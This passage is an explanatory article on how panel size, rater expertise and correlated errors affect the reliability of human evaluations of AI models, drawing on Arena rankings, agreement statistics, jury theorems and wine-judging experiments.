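# How panel size and the mix of experts and lay raters affect the reliability of AI model evaluations

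## What makes a human verdict on an AI model reliable?

Human evaluation of AI means asking people to judge what AI models produce. Developers use it to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use it for work that has no answer key, such as advice, explanation or creative writing. The people who judge are called raters, and a panel is the set of raters whose judgments go into one verdict. An item is what they judge, usually a prompt with one answer or two to compare. Some panels consist of experts trained in the subject, and others of lay raters such as crowd workers or ordinary users.

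Raters of different ages can rank the same two models in opposite order. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who chatted with two anonymous models at once and said which was better. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first of 28 models among American raters aged 18 to 34, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini ranked first and Magistral fifth among Americans aged 55 and over.

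Some of this could be chance. The group ranks are estimates from a statistical model of everyone's votes, not counts of direct contests between Magistral and Gemini, and several models just below the top were too close to separate. But the pattern is stronger in the British estimates, where Magistral ranks second among the young and tenth among the old. Raters also chose their own topics, so the two age groups may have been judging answers to different questions. And all three authors work for Prolific, the recruitment platform that supplied the raters and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. Age still looks like a real influence, since it moved a model's rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

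### Why raters disagree

Leaving luck in the choice of items aside, raters disagree for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

A rater can score the same answer differently at different times, perhaps giving it 6 out of 10 on a tired afternoon and 8 the next morning. These errors go in both directions, so their effect on the average shrinks as the panel grows.

Raters can also differ in their criteria or taste. Petrova and colleagues asked about several qualities separately, and Magistral ranked second for how smoothly the conversation flowed, seventh for task performance and reasoning, and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. A rater who cares mostly about flow and one who cares mostly about reasoning can keep disagreeing about Magistral even if each rates consistently. Adding raters brings the result closer to the average taste of the kind of people on the panel, but it does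 not remove their disagreement.

Partisan bias is a preference for one side that is unrelated to the output, as when an employee votes for their employer's model. Adding raters reduces this bias only if their loyalties happen to cancel out.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than differences between raters or noise. It runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely a second panel of the same kind would agree with the first. Validity is whether the verdict reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and a reliable panel can lack it. For example, another few thousand young Americans would probably rank Magistral near the top again, but that result would not help a company whose customers are retired. Capture occurs when an interested party steers the verdict through the raters, the rules or what the raters see. A captured panel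 may look very reliable, because people who share a bias agree with each other.

### Scores, votes and checklists

The oldest format is a score on a scale, say from 1 to 10. Scores show how large a difference is, but people use scales differently, and one rater's 7 is another's 9. To combine them, a panel needs a rule:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number.
- The median is the middle score once they are in order.
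- The trimmed mean is the average left after dropping a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores.

For the scores 1, 7, 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 6.4, the median is 7, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, is 7.3. The single 1 lowers the mean but has little effect on the median or the trimmed mean.

In a pairwise vote, a rater only picks the better of two outputs. A harsh rater is harsh on both, so harshness doesn't affect the choice. This is why Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes for their public website, where they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. A vote doesn't show whether the winner was any good, so the site also offers buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

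With a checklist, the rater marks each criterion as met or not, such as whether the answer gives the right dose or mentions a dangerous interaction. The score is the number or share of criteria met. Checklists leave less room for the rater's taste but more for the taste of whoever writes the list. Many expert evaluations use a simpler format, a single label with a written definition. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark AI answers as correct only if they were medically accurate, sufficiently complete and free of false statements. The physicians could abstain on questions outside their expertise.

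### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. This limits partisan bias, although determined voters have found ways around it.

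Arena had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. The text leaderboard it published on June 10, 2026 drew on 6,820,793 votes and covered 366 models (Arena, 2026). Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month, according to an article on its October funding round by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualized revenue at $100 million, from selling detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies. Arena therefore takes money from firms whose models it ranks, which is one reason the risk of capture by those firms matters here.

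No visitor compares all 366 models, so Arena needs a way to join millions of separate votes into one order. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number, its rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 is a convention from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predicted odds unchanged, so only the differences between ratings matter.

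The formula makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. In early data from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, odds of about 2.1 to 1, and the older GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 59%, about 1.4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives a predicted win rate for GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-3.5-Turbo of about 75%, close to the actual 77%.

Rating gaps make the differences between models look bigger than they are. In the week of November 16, 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of Arena's rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520, a gap that corresponds to a 51% win rate for Carbon. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 29th place with 1482 points, would still be expected to win about 44% of its battles against Carbon. *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI models as data-science agents, has a clearer winner,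 with Claude Opus 5 leading the runner-up by 133 points, which corresponds to a 68% win rate. With only 2,038 votes, though, the 95% interval for that lead runs from 72.5 to 195.6 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

More votes narrow such intervals. On Arena's June leaderboard, a model with 8,173 votes had a margin of error of ±7 points, and one with 61,974 votes had a margin of ±3. These margins measure only reliability, and only for the kind of people who visit Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected these visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The pooled ranking gives each model one score, so it cannot show when groups of voters prefer different models. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted Arena's votes by the language of the prompt and calculated how often two randomly drawn groups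 would prefer opposite models. For the five most divided pairs of models, this would happen 42% to 47% of the time, and the split was usually between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source version of its method, extends the Bradley-Terry model to account for contextual factors. Arena uses this kind of extension to correct for an answer's style, but the correction does not determine whose preferences should count.

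### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters whenever one label is common, because they would often match by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two raters check 100 answers for harmful content:

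| | B: acceptable | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **A: harmful** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

If two raters each call 94 of the same 100 answers acceptable and the other six harmful, and they agree on 92 answers, their raw agreement is 92%. Two people who labeled answers at random in those proportions would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of them. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is therefore (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If each rater had instead called half the answers harmful, and they had still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84.

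Statisticians sometimes treat this as a defect of kappa, and it does make values hard to compare between datasets. In this table, however, the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers are harmful. Of the ten answers that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only two. The 92% agreement is therefore almost useless for judging how reliably the raters find harmful answers.

To test the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles from each of two match-ups and gave them to experts, Berkeley graduate students who spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Crowd and experts agreed 73% to 83% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for two experts. They attributed the disagreement between experts mostly to prompts with no right answer, where the choice is a matter of taste, and the extra gap between crowd and experts mostly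 to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. A larger crowd will average out these mistakes if they are occasional and scattered, but not if most voters believe the same confidently stated falsehood.

The paper concludes that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo took part in every one of these battles and won most of them, whoever judged. In the match-up with Llama-2-13B, the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 79% of battles by chance. They actually agreed on 90%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.5. For the four pairings of crowd with expert, the same calculation gives between about zero and 0.4. These figures are rough because the published percentages do not show how ties were counted, and such lopsided match-ups are a poor test of anyone's judgment. Still, they support the crowd's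 reliability much less strongly than the raw percentages suggest.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Philipp and colleagues used both measures with ten physicians, who reached an average kappa of 0.61 on whether an answer was correct but an alpha of only 0.21 on whether the question was easy, medium or hard. The two statistics are not strictly interchangeable, but a difference that large suggests that a panel's reliability depends on what it is asked to judge. The physicians were fairly reliable in judging correctness, for which they had a written standard, but unreliable in judging difficulty, which they rated by impression.

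The usual measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between items divided by the total variance. Suppose real differences between items contribute 1.0 to the variance of the scores, differences in raters' strictness contribute 0.5, and everything else contributes 1.5. The intraclass correlation is then 1.0 / 3.0, or 0.33. If only the order of the items matters and every rater scores every item, differences in strictness can be left out, and the correlation rises to 1.0 / 2.5, or 0.40. Both figures give the reliability of a single rater and can be used to calculate how much each extra rater adds.

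### Why people still do the judging

An AI judge costs far less than a physician and doesn't tire, and some agree with experts almost as closely as experts agree with each other. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the physicians' consensus with a kappa of 0.69, against 0.71 for a physician compared with the consensus of the others. However, four of the five models that had both written and judged answers rated their own more favourably than judges from other model families did. Most AI judges also hardly ever abstained, while physicians abstained more often as questions got harder. Many of these judges were small models, and stronger ones may well do better, but checking them requires human ratings. *DSArena* tested three newer AI judges on 500 comparisons that people had already judged, using the human votes as the standard.

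AI judges also tend to agree with one another, but that doesn't mean they are accurate. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and AI judges rated a recommender system's explanations for its suggestions. The people disagreed among themselves much more than the AI judges did, and only one type of explanation, the baseline, held the same place in both groups' rankings. The AI judges would count as the more reliable panel by the measures above. But an evaluation of which explanations people find helpful has to measure people's opinions, which AI judges can only predict.

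## How much does each extra rater add?

A rater's score for an answer combines the answer's true quality with the rater's own error. Averaging several raters' scores for the same answer reduces the error, because their errors differ and partly cancel, but does not change the contribution of the answer's quality. If the errors are independent, meaning that one rater's error does not help predict another's, the error variance of the average is the error variance of one rater divided by the number of raters, k.

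A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 turns this into a statement about reliability. Let r be the single-rater reliability, and choose units in which one rater's scores have a total variance of 1. Differences between items then contribute r to that variance, and errors contribute 1 − r. In the average of k raters, the items still contribute r, but the errors contribute only (1 − r)/k. The panel's reliability R is the items' share of what remains:

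R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the panel needed to reach a target:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a target of 0.8 this simplifies to 4(1 − r)/r. The table rounds up to whole raters.

| Single-rater reliability | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 | Raters for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

The gain from each extra rater shrinks quickly. With a single-rater reliability of 0.4, a second rater raises the panel's reliability from 0.40 to 0.57, but a tenth raises it only from 0.86 to 0.87. The table also shows that better instructions can reduce the number of raters needed. If a clearer definition of a good answer raises single-rater reliability from 0.2 to 0.4, the panel needs six raters instead of sixteen to reach 0.8.

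The formula predicts the reliability of real panels well. For *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), Wong and Paritosh twice repeated an old experiment in which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. Comparing one rating per pair from each repeat gave a reliability of 0.57, and comparing the averages of 13 ratings gave 0.94. Using only two ratings per pair, the Spearman-Brown formula closely predicted the measured reliability for panels of up to 13. However, the formula applies to averages. Majority votes on yes-or-no labels need a different calculation, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for them.

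A larger panel can also make up for less reliable raters. In *SummEval*, a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, put single-rater reliability for coherence at 0.56 among the experts and 0.49 among the crowdworkers. The formula gives a reliability of 0.79 for three such experts and 0.83 for five such crowdworkers. The crowd panel is therefore slightly more reliable, but that is little evidence that its scores are correct.

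### When raters make the same mistakes

Extra raters add less when their errors are not independent. Raters who all trust a confident tone will overrate the same wrong answers, and averaging their scores does not remove that error.

Suppose that each rater's error has variance σ² and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of c. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

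(kσ² + k(k − 1)cσ²) / k² = σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

The part (1 − c)/k shrinks as the panel grows. The part c does not. Setting this variance equal to that of an independent panel gives the effective panel size, the number of independent raters who would do equally well:

effective size = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

As the number of raters k grows, the equivalent number of independent raters approaches 1/c, where c is the correlation between raters, but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty raters are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than ten.

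| Actual raters | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for survey samples in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise concluded that any set of sources with positively correlated errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Correlation reduces the effective size of large panels most. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises a panel of three from 2.5 effective raters to 2.7, but raises a panel of a hundred from 9 to 17. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* gives an intuitive reason. A very small crowd often lands on one side of the true value by chance, whereas a large one does so mainly when its members err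 in the same direction.

Agreement between raters can't reveal an error they all share, because that error looks the same as a real feature of the item. Suppose that real quality contributes 1.0 to the variance of the scores, a shared error 0.5 and private errors 1.5. Raters agree on both the quality and the shared error, so the single-rater reliability is (1.0 + 0.5)/3.0, or 0.5. Twenty raters would have a reliability of 0.95, but real quality would account for only 63% of the variance in their average score. Adding more raters could raise that share to at most 67%.

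The *SummEval* experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's earlier scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The experts may have corrected real mistakes or moved towards the majority. If they conformed, the reliability of 0.79 is higher than three new experts working alone would achieve.

Estimating the correlation requires a standard for correct answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI models from seven families as judges on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had been answered by 100 people, and the majority answer served as the standard. On the main set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could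 never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Those models are no longer the newest, but a larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of question and found that the panel provided 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. When they instead measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human answers, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people.

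Human panels look better, though the evidence is thin. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate is the best reason in this literature to treat 0.1 as plausible. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random for each question from the 100 people's answers, rather than following the same ten people through the questions. In such a simulation, errors are correlated only because some questions mislead more people than others. Ten colleagues with the same training could well share more of their mistakes.

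### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many evaluations take a majority vote instead of an average. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes when a larger group of voters should be more accurate. It covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and assumes that voters err independently and all have the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, a larger (odd-sized) group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy approaches zero.

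| Raters | Majority correct, p = 0.6 | Majority correct, p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 21 | 83% | 32% |
| 51 | 93% | 24% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

A rater who is right 45% of the time is slightly worse than a coin flip, but the majority of 101 such raters is wrong 84% of the time. This can easily happen in AI evaluation. If a false answer is fluent enough to persuade 55% of lay raters, a larger lay panel is more likely to endorse it than a smaller one.

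The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that judgments of taste may not have one. When raters choose the warmer of two replies, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of what similar people prefer.

### Replies to the independence assumption

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that, under the theorem, 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would have a majority accuracy of 0.99999999987. They attribute this absurd result to the assumption that voters' errors are independent, which can fail even when voters don't influence each other. If a government in late 2007 had asked its economic advisers whether a recession was coming and forbidden them to talk to one another, they would still have read the same published figures and used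 the same theories. If the banks' balance sheets looked healthier than they were, most of the advisers would have been wrong together. Similarly, keeping raters in separate rooms prevents copying but does not make their errors independent. Raters who look up a medical claim on the same mistaken web page will make the same mistake.

When all raters judge from the same evidence, the quality of that evidence limits how accurate a large panel can be. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as the jury grows, majority accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%.

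If the shared evidence is held fixed, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But when that evidence is misleading, the typical voter is more often wrong than right, so the theorem's requirement that p exceed one half is not met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by letting p, the raters' accuracy, vary from case to case. They require only that p lie a given distance above one half at least as often as it lies the same distance below, so 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3. Larger groups are then still better than smaller ones, but they remain fallible. Suppose that raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. One rater is right on 62% of all items, a majority of five on 70%, and a majority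 of twenty-one on 78%, and no panel of any size can exceed 80%.

Other theorists keep the votes correlated and study when the theorem's conclusions still hold. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that they hold if the average correlation stays below a limit, which gets lower as the group grows. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size, after which adding jurors makes it more accurate. In his model, which includes only correlations between pairs of jurors, three jurors who are each right 60% of the time and have a correlation of 0.4 reach a correct majority 59% of the time, slightly less often than a single juror would be right. Kaniovski also constructed a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy.

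Both results are possible because pairwise correlation does not settle how a majority will behave. A common shortcut, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to teams of AI agents, treats correlated voters as if they were an independent group of the effective size. For voters who are right 60% of the time and have a correlation of 0.1, the shortcut puts the accuracy of an unlimited panel at about 74%. The true figure could be far higher or lower:

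- In a model from *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), everyone copies one common vote with some probability and otherwise votes independently. If they copy 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.1 and an unlimited panel is right 96% of the time.
- If raters are instead right 75.5% of the time on half the items and 44.5% on the other half, the average accuracy is still 60% and the correlation still 0.1. An unlimited panel is now right on only half the items, and so does worse than one rater.

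The effective size is the correct measure of random error for averages of scores, but only a rough guide for majority votes, where the share of items on which most raters are wrong matters more. An evaluator can estimate that share by having a careful reference panel check a sample of the majority's verdicts.

Pivato (2017) shows in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. The cap of 1/c assumes that each new rater shares as much error with the others as existing raters do, so it does not apply if new raters differ enough in training, sources and habits that each shares errors with only a small part of the panel.

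### A few accurate raters or many weaker ones

Suppose that an evaluator can hire three experts or a larger number of lay raters, and will average their scores. Let one expert's error variance be 1 and one lay rater's be 2, and let the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1. The three experts' average has an error variance of 0.1 + 0.9/3, or 0.40. What the lay panel can achieve depends almost entirely on how much error its members share:

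- If the lay raters' correlation is also 0.1, their error variance is 0.2 + 1.8/k, and nine of them match the three experts.
- If it is 0.2, their error variance is 0.4 + 1.6/k. They get ever closer to the three experts and never catch up.
- If it is 0.3, their error variance cannot fall below 0.60, and two experts, at 0.55, beat a lay panel of any size.

These numbers are invented, and real differences between experts and lay raters vary with the task. But the example shows why one expert may not be equivalent to any number of lay raters.

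When ratings are averaged, adding another rater of the same kind never makes the result less reliable, but the benefit soon becomes small. A convenient stopping point is k = (1 − c)/c, where k is the number of raters and c is the correlation between their errors. At that size, the shared and individual parts of the remaining error variance are equal. For a correlation of 0.1, this gives nine raters. Doubling the panel to eighteen would double its cost but only reduce the error variance from 20% to 15% of a single rater's.

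When a panel decides by majority vote, adding raters can make it less accurate. Suppose that lay raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items, which are easy, and 40% of the time on the other fifth, which contain a plausible falsehood. With five raters, the majority is already almost always right on the easy items, so adding more helps little. On the hard items, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

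| Raters | Easy items correct | Hard items correct | All items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| 21 | nearly 100% | 17.4% | 83.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

In this case, a lay panel is most accurate with five members, and a panel of unlimited size is no more accurate than a single lay rater. One expert who is right 86% of the time would be more accurate than a lay panel of any size. The case doesn't meet Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition, which requires an accuracy of 60% to be at least as common across items as one of 40%, because lay raters are 40% accurate on a fifth of the items and 60% accurate on none.

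Biologists have found the same pattern in models of animal groups. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* explains that a larger group first gains from pooling its members' independent information, but a cue that all of them perceive alike gradually comes to dominate the decision. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making*, accuracy grew steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments studied, and a finite, often small, group was usually best. These models can't be used to set the size of a rating panel, but people judging AI output are just as likely to have some independent information and some misleading information that they all share.

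When raters differ in accuracy, the less accurate ones can outvote the most accurate. Suppose two independent lay raters join an expert who is right 80% of the time, and each person has one vote. The majority is more accurate than the expert alone only if the lay raters are each right more than two-thirds of the time. Lay raters who are right 70% of the time raise the accuracy to 83%, while lay raters who are right 55% of the time lower it to 70%. However, *More, better or different?* (2024) restates a classical result that a jury of unequal members is more accurate than an equally large jury of identical members with the same average accuracy. For example, the majority of three independent raters with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30% is right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for three raters at 60%. An evaluator who knew which rater was right 90% of the time would get much more accurate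 answers by asking only that person.

### Scoring one answer or ranking two models

All these panel sizes are for judging a single item. Developers more often want to know which of two models is better across hundreds of prompts. For that, the ratings of any one prompt can be quite unreliable, because their errors also average out across prompts.

Suppose that raters score both models' answers to each of N prompts, and that each prompt gets K ratings of the gap between them. Let u be the variance of the true gap from prompt to prompt and e the variance of the error in one rating of it. If the errors are independent, the variance of the estimated average gap is

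(u + e/K) / N

With u = 1 and e = 4, one rating has a reliability of only 0.2, and it takes 16 raters to measure the gap on a particular prompt with a reliability of 0.8. But 400 prompts with a single rating each give an average gap with a standard error of 0.11 points, small enough to detect a true difference of 0.3. Putting 16 raters on every prompt would cut the standard error to 0.06, but at sixteen times the cost. Adding prompts is often a cheaper way to reach the same standard error.

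The calculation needs a correction because raters can favor a particular model on every prompt. If one person who likes long answers rates all 400 prompts, the effect of that preference does not average out. Let p be the variance between raters in how much they favor one of the two models, and let m be the number of different people who share the work equally. The extra variance is then about p/m. With p = 0.04, using a single rater roughly doubles the standard error, from 0.11 to 0.23 points, while using forty people who rate ten prompts each leaves it at about 0.12. One rating per prompt can therefore be enough for a ranking, as long as the ratings don't all come from one person. If the whole pool of raters likes long answers, adding prompts or more people from that pool will reduce the standard error but not the bias.

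High reliability on single items does not guarantee a useful ranking. The *SummEval* summaries came from 16 systems, each of which summarized the same 100 articles. Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each panel's average scores depended on which system had written the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the quality they were scoring, and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance alone would produce. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, but to a significant extent this was because they scored summaries of some articles higher than summaries of others, whichever system had written them. Adding five more crowdworkers of the same kind would raise the reliability of their coherence scores from 0.83 to 0.91, but would probably still not show which system was better.

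## How consistent are experts with themselves? Evidence from wine judging

Two raters may disagree about an answer because their tastes differ or because each scores inconsistently from day to day. Comparing their scores can't separate these explanations. An evaluator can separate them by giving the same rater the same item twice without saying so, a technique known as the hidden replicate. The item and the rater's taste stay the same, so any difference between the two scores comes from the rater's inconsistency or from circumstances such as tiredness.

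Suppose one rater's scores have a variance of 1, a rater's first and second scores for the same items have a correlation of 0.5, and different raters' scores have a correlation of 0.3. Inconsistency then accounts for 0.5 of the variance, differences in taste for 0.2, and whatever the raters agree on for 0.3. With two ratings per item, asking one rater twice leaves an error variance of 0.2 + 0.5/2, or 0.45. Asking two raters once each leaves 0.2/2 + 0.5/2, or 0.35, because averaging two raters also halves the variance from taste. Hidden replicates therefore help diagnose a panel's problems, but once the diagnosis is done, the money is better spent on new raters.

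The best-known experiments with hidden replicates took place at wine competitions, where experts score dozens of anonymous glasses in a row and can't easily recognize one they have already tasted.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in northern California. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he wondered why wines like his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair wine competition to let him test the judges.

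*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports how consistently judges scored the same wine from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel received a series of 30 glasses, which included sets of three poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

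Hodgson told Storr, in *Wine tasting*, that a judge's scores for the same wine typically varied by four points on a scale from 80 to 100. A difference of that size can easily change the wine's medal. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine, for example, sets its thresholds for Bronze, Silver and Gold at 80, 85 and 90 points. At eight of the ten scores between 80 and 89, four more points would earn a wine a higher medal.

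Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance, which separates the variation in a panel's scores that depends on the wine from the variation that depends on other things, such as who gave the score. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the wine. Something else influenced the other panels' awards, though quality may have influenced them too.

For comparison with the 10%, a judge who chose at random between no award, Bronze, Silver and Gold would give all three glasses the same award 6% of the time. Few people can meet the strict standard of giving identical awards, so near misses matter too. Bodington, a wine researcher, counted them across four tastings in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017). About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two-thirds within two ranks, which is closer than chance alone would probably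 produce.

Robert Ashton's 2012 review, *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges*, found a mean correlation of about 0.5 between a judge's repeated scores. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) found that most correlations between two judges' scores for the same wines at the 2019 State Fair fell between 0.3 and 0.7. If two judges had identical tastes but each judge's repeated scores had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two judges' scores would also be only 0.5. Much of the apparent disagreement between wine experts could therefore be inconsistency, although these figures come from different tastings and are only roughly comparable.

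### Do gold medals repeat?

Judges at a competition usually taste each wine once, so the awards depend on just one of the scores that each judge might have given it. *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) used hidden replicates, in which judges unknowingly score the same wine more than once, to show that the awards would have been different if they had been based on the scores the judges would give on average.

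Hodgson (2009) followed more than 4,000 wines through 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold-winning wines received no award in another competition. Winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another.

Random awards could easily produce that many winners. If every competition gave gold to a random tenth of its entries (an assumed rate), a wine entered in six competitions would have a 47% chance of winning at least once. A winery that enters enough competitions can therefore expect to win a medal even if the awards are random.

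This study provides less evidence about individual judges than the State Fair experiment. The competitions had different judges and rules, and Hodgson acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* that wineries might have sent uneven samples. Joe Roberts, a wine educator, objected in the same article that a medal from a well-run contest could be meaningful and still look random in pooled data. That is possible, though Roberts conceded that consumers cannot tell which contests are well run.

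Complete independence is also hard to reconcile with the positive correlations between State Fair judges. If judges agree about quality at all, a wine that has won gold once should be somewhat more likely to win again. One explanation is that they mostly agree about bad wines, which fits Hodgson's finding that they are more consistent about what they dislike. Such agreement raises the correlation between judges but doesn't help predict which good wine will win gold. Another explanation is that some of the agreement comes from the form State Fair judges get, which lists each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and sugar. This would happen if they shared expectations about, say, sweet wines.

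The same could happen in AI evaluation. Raters may agree that a garbled answer is worse than a sensible one, which gives the panel respectable reliability overall, but still choose almost at random between two good answers. An evaluator comparing two strong models should measure consistency on pairs of good answers, because including many obvious failures will overstate how consistent raters are on those pairs.

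### What a small team adds

If three judges share the same taste, make independent errors and each have a self-consistency of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of 0.75. Combining scores improves reliability less evenly in real teams. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) used 15 years of data on 571 experts who took an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. Three-quarters of them were winemakers. They scored wines out of 20 and knew that the course was testing them, but not which wines were duplicates.

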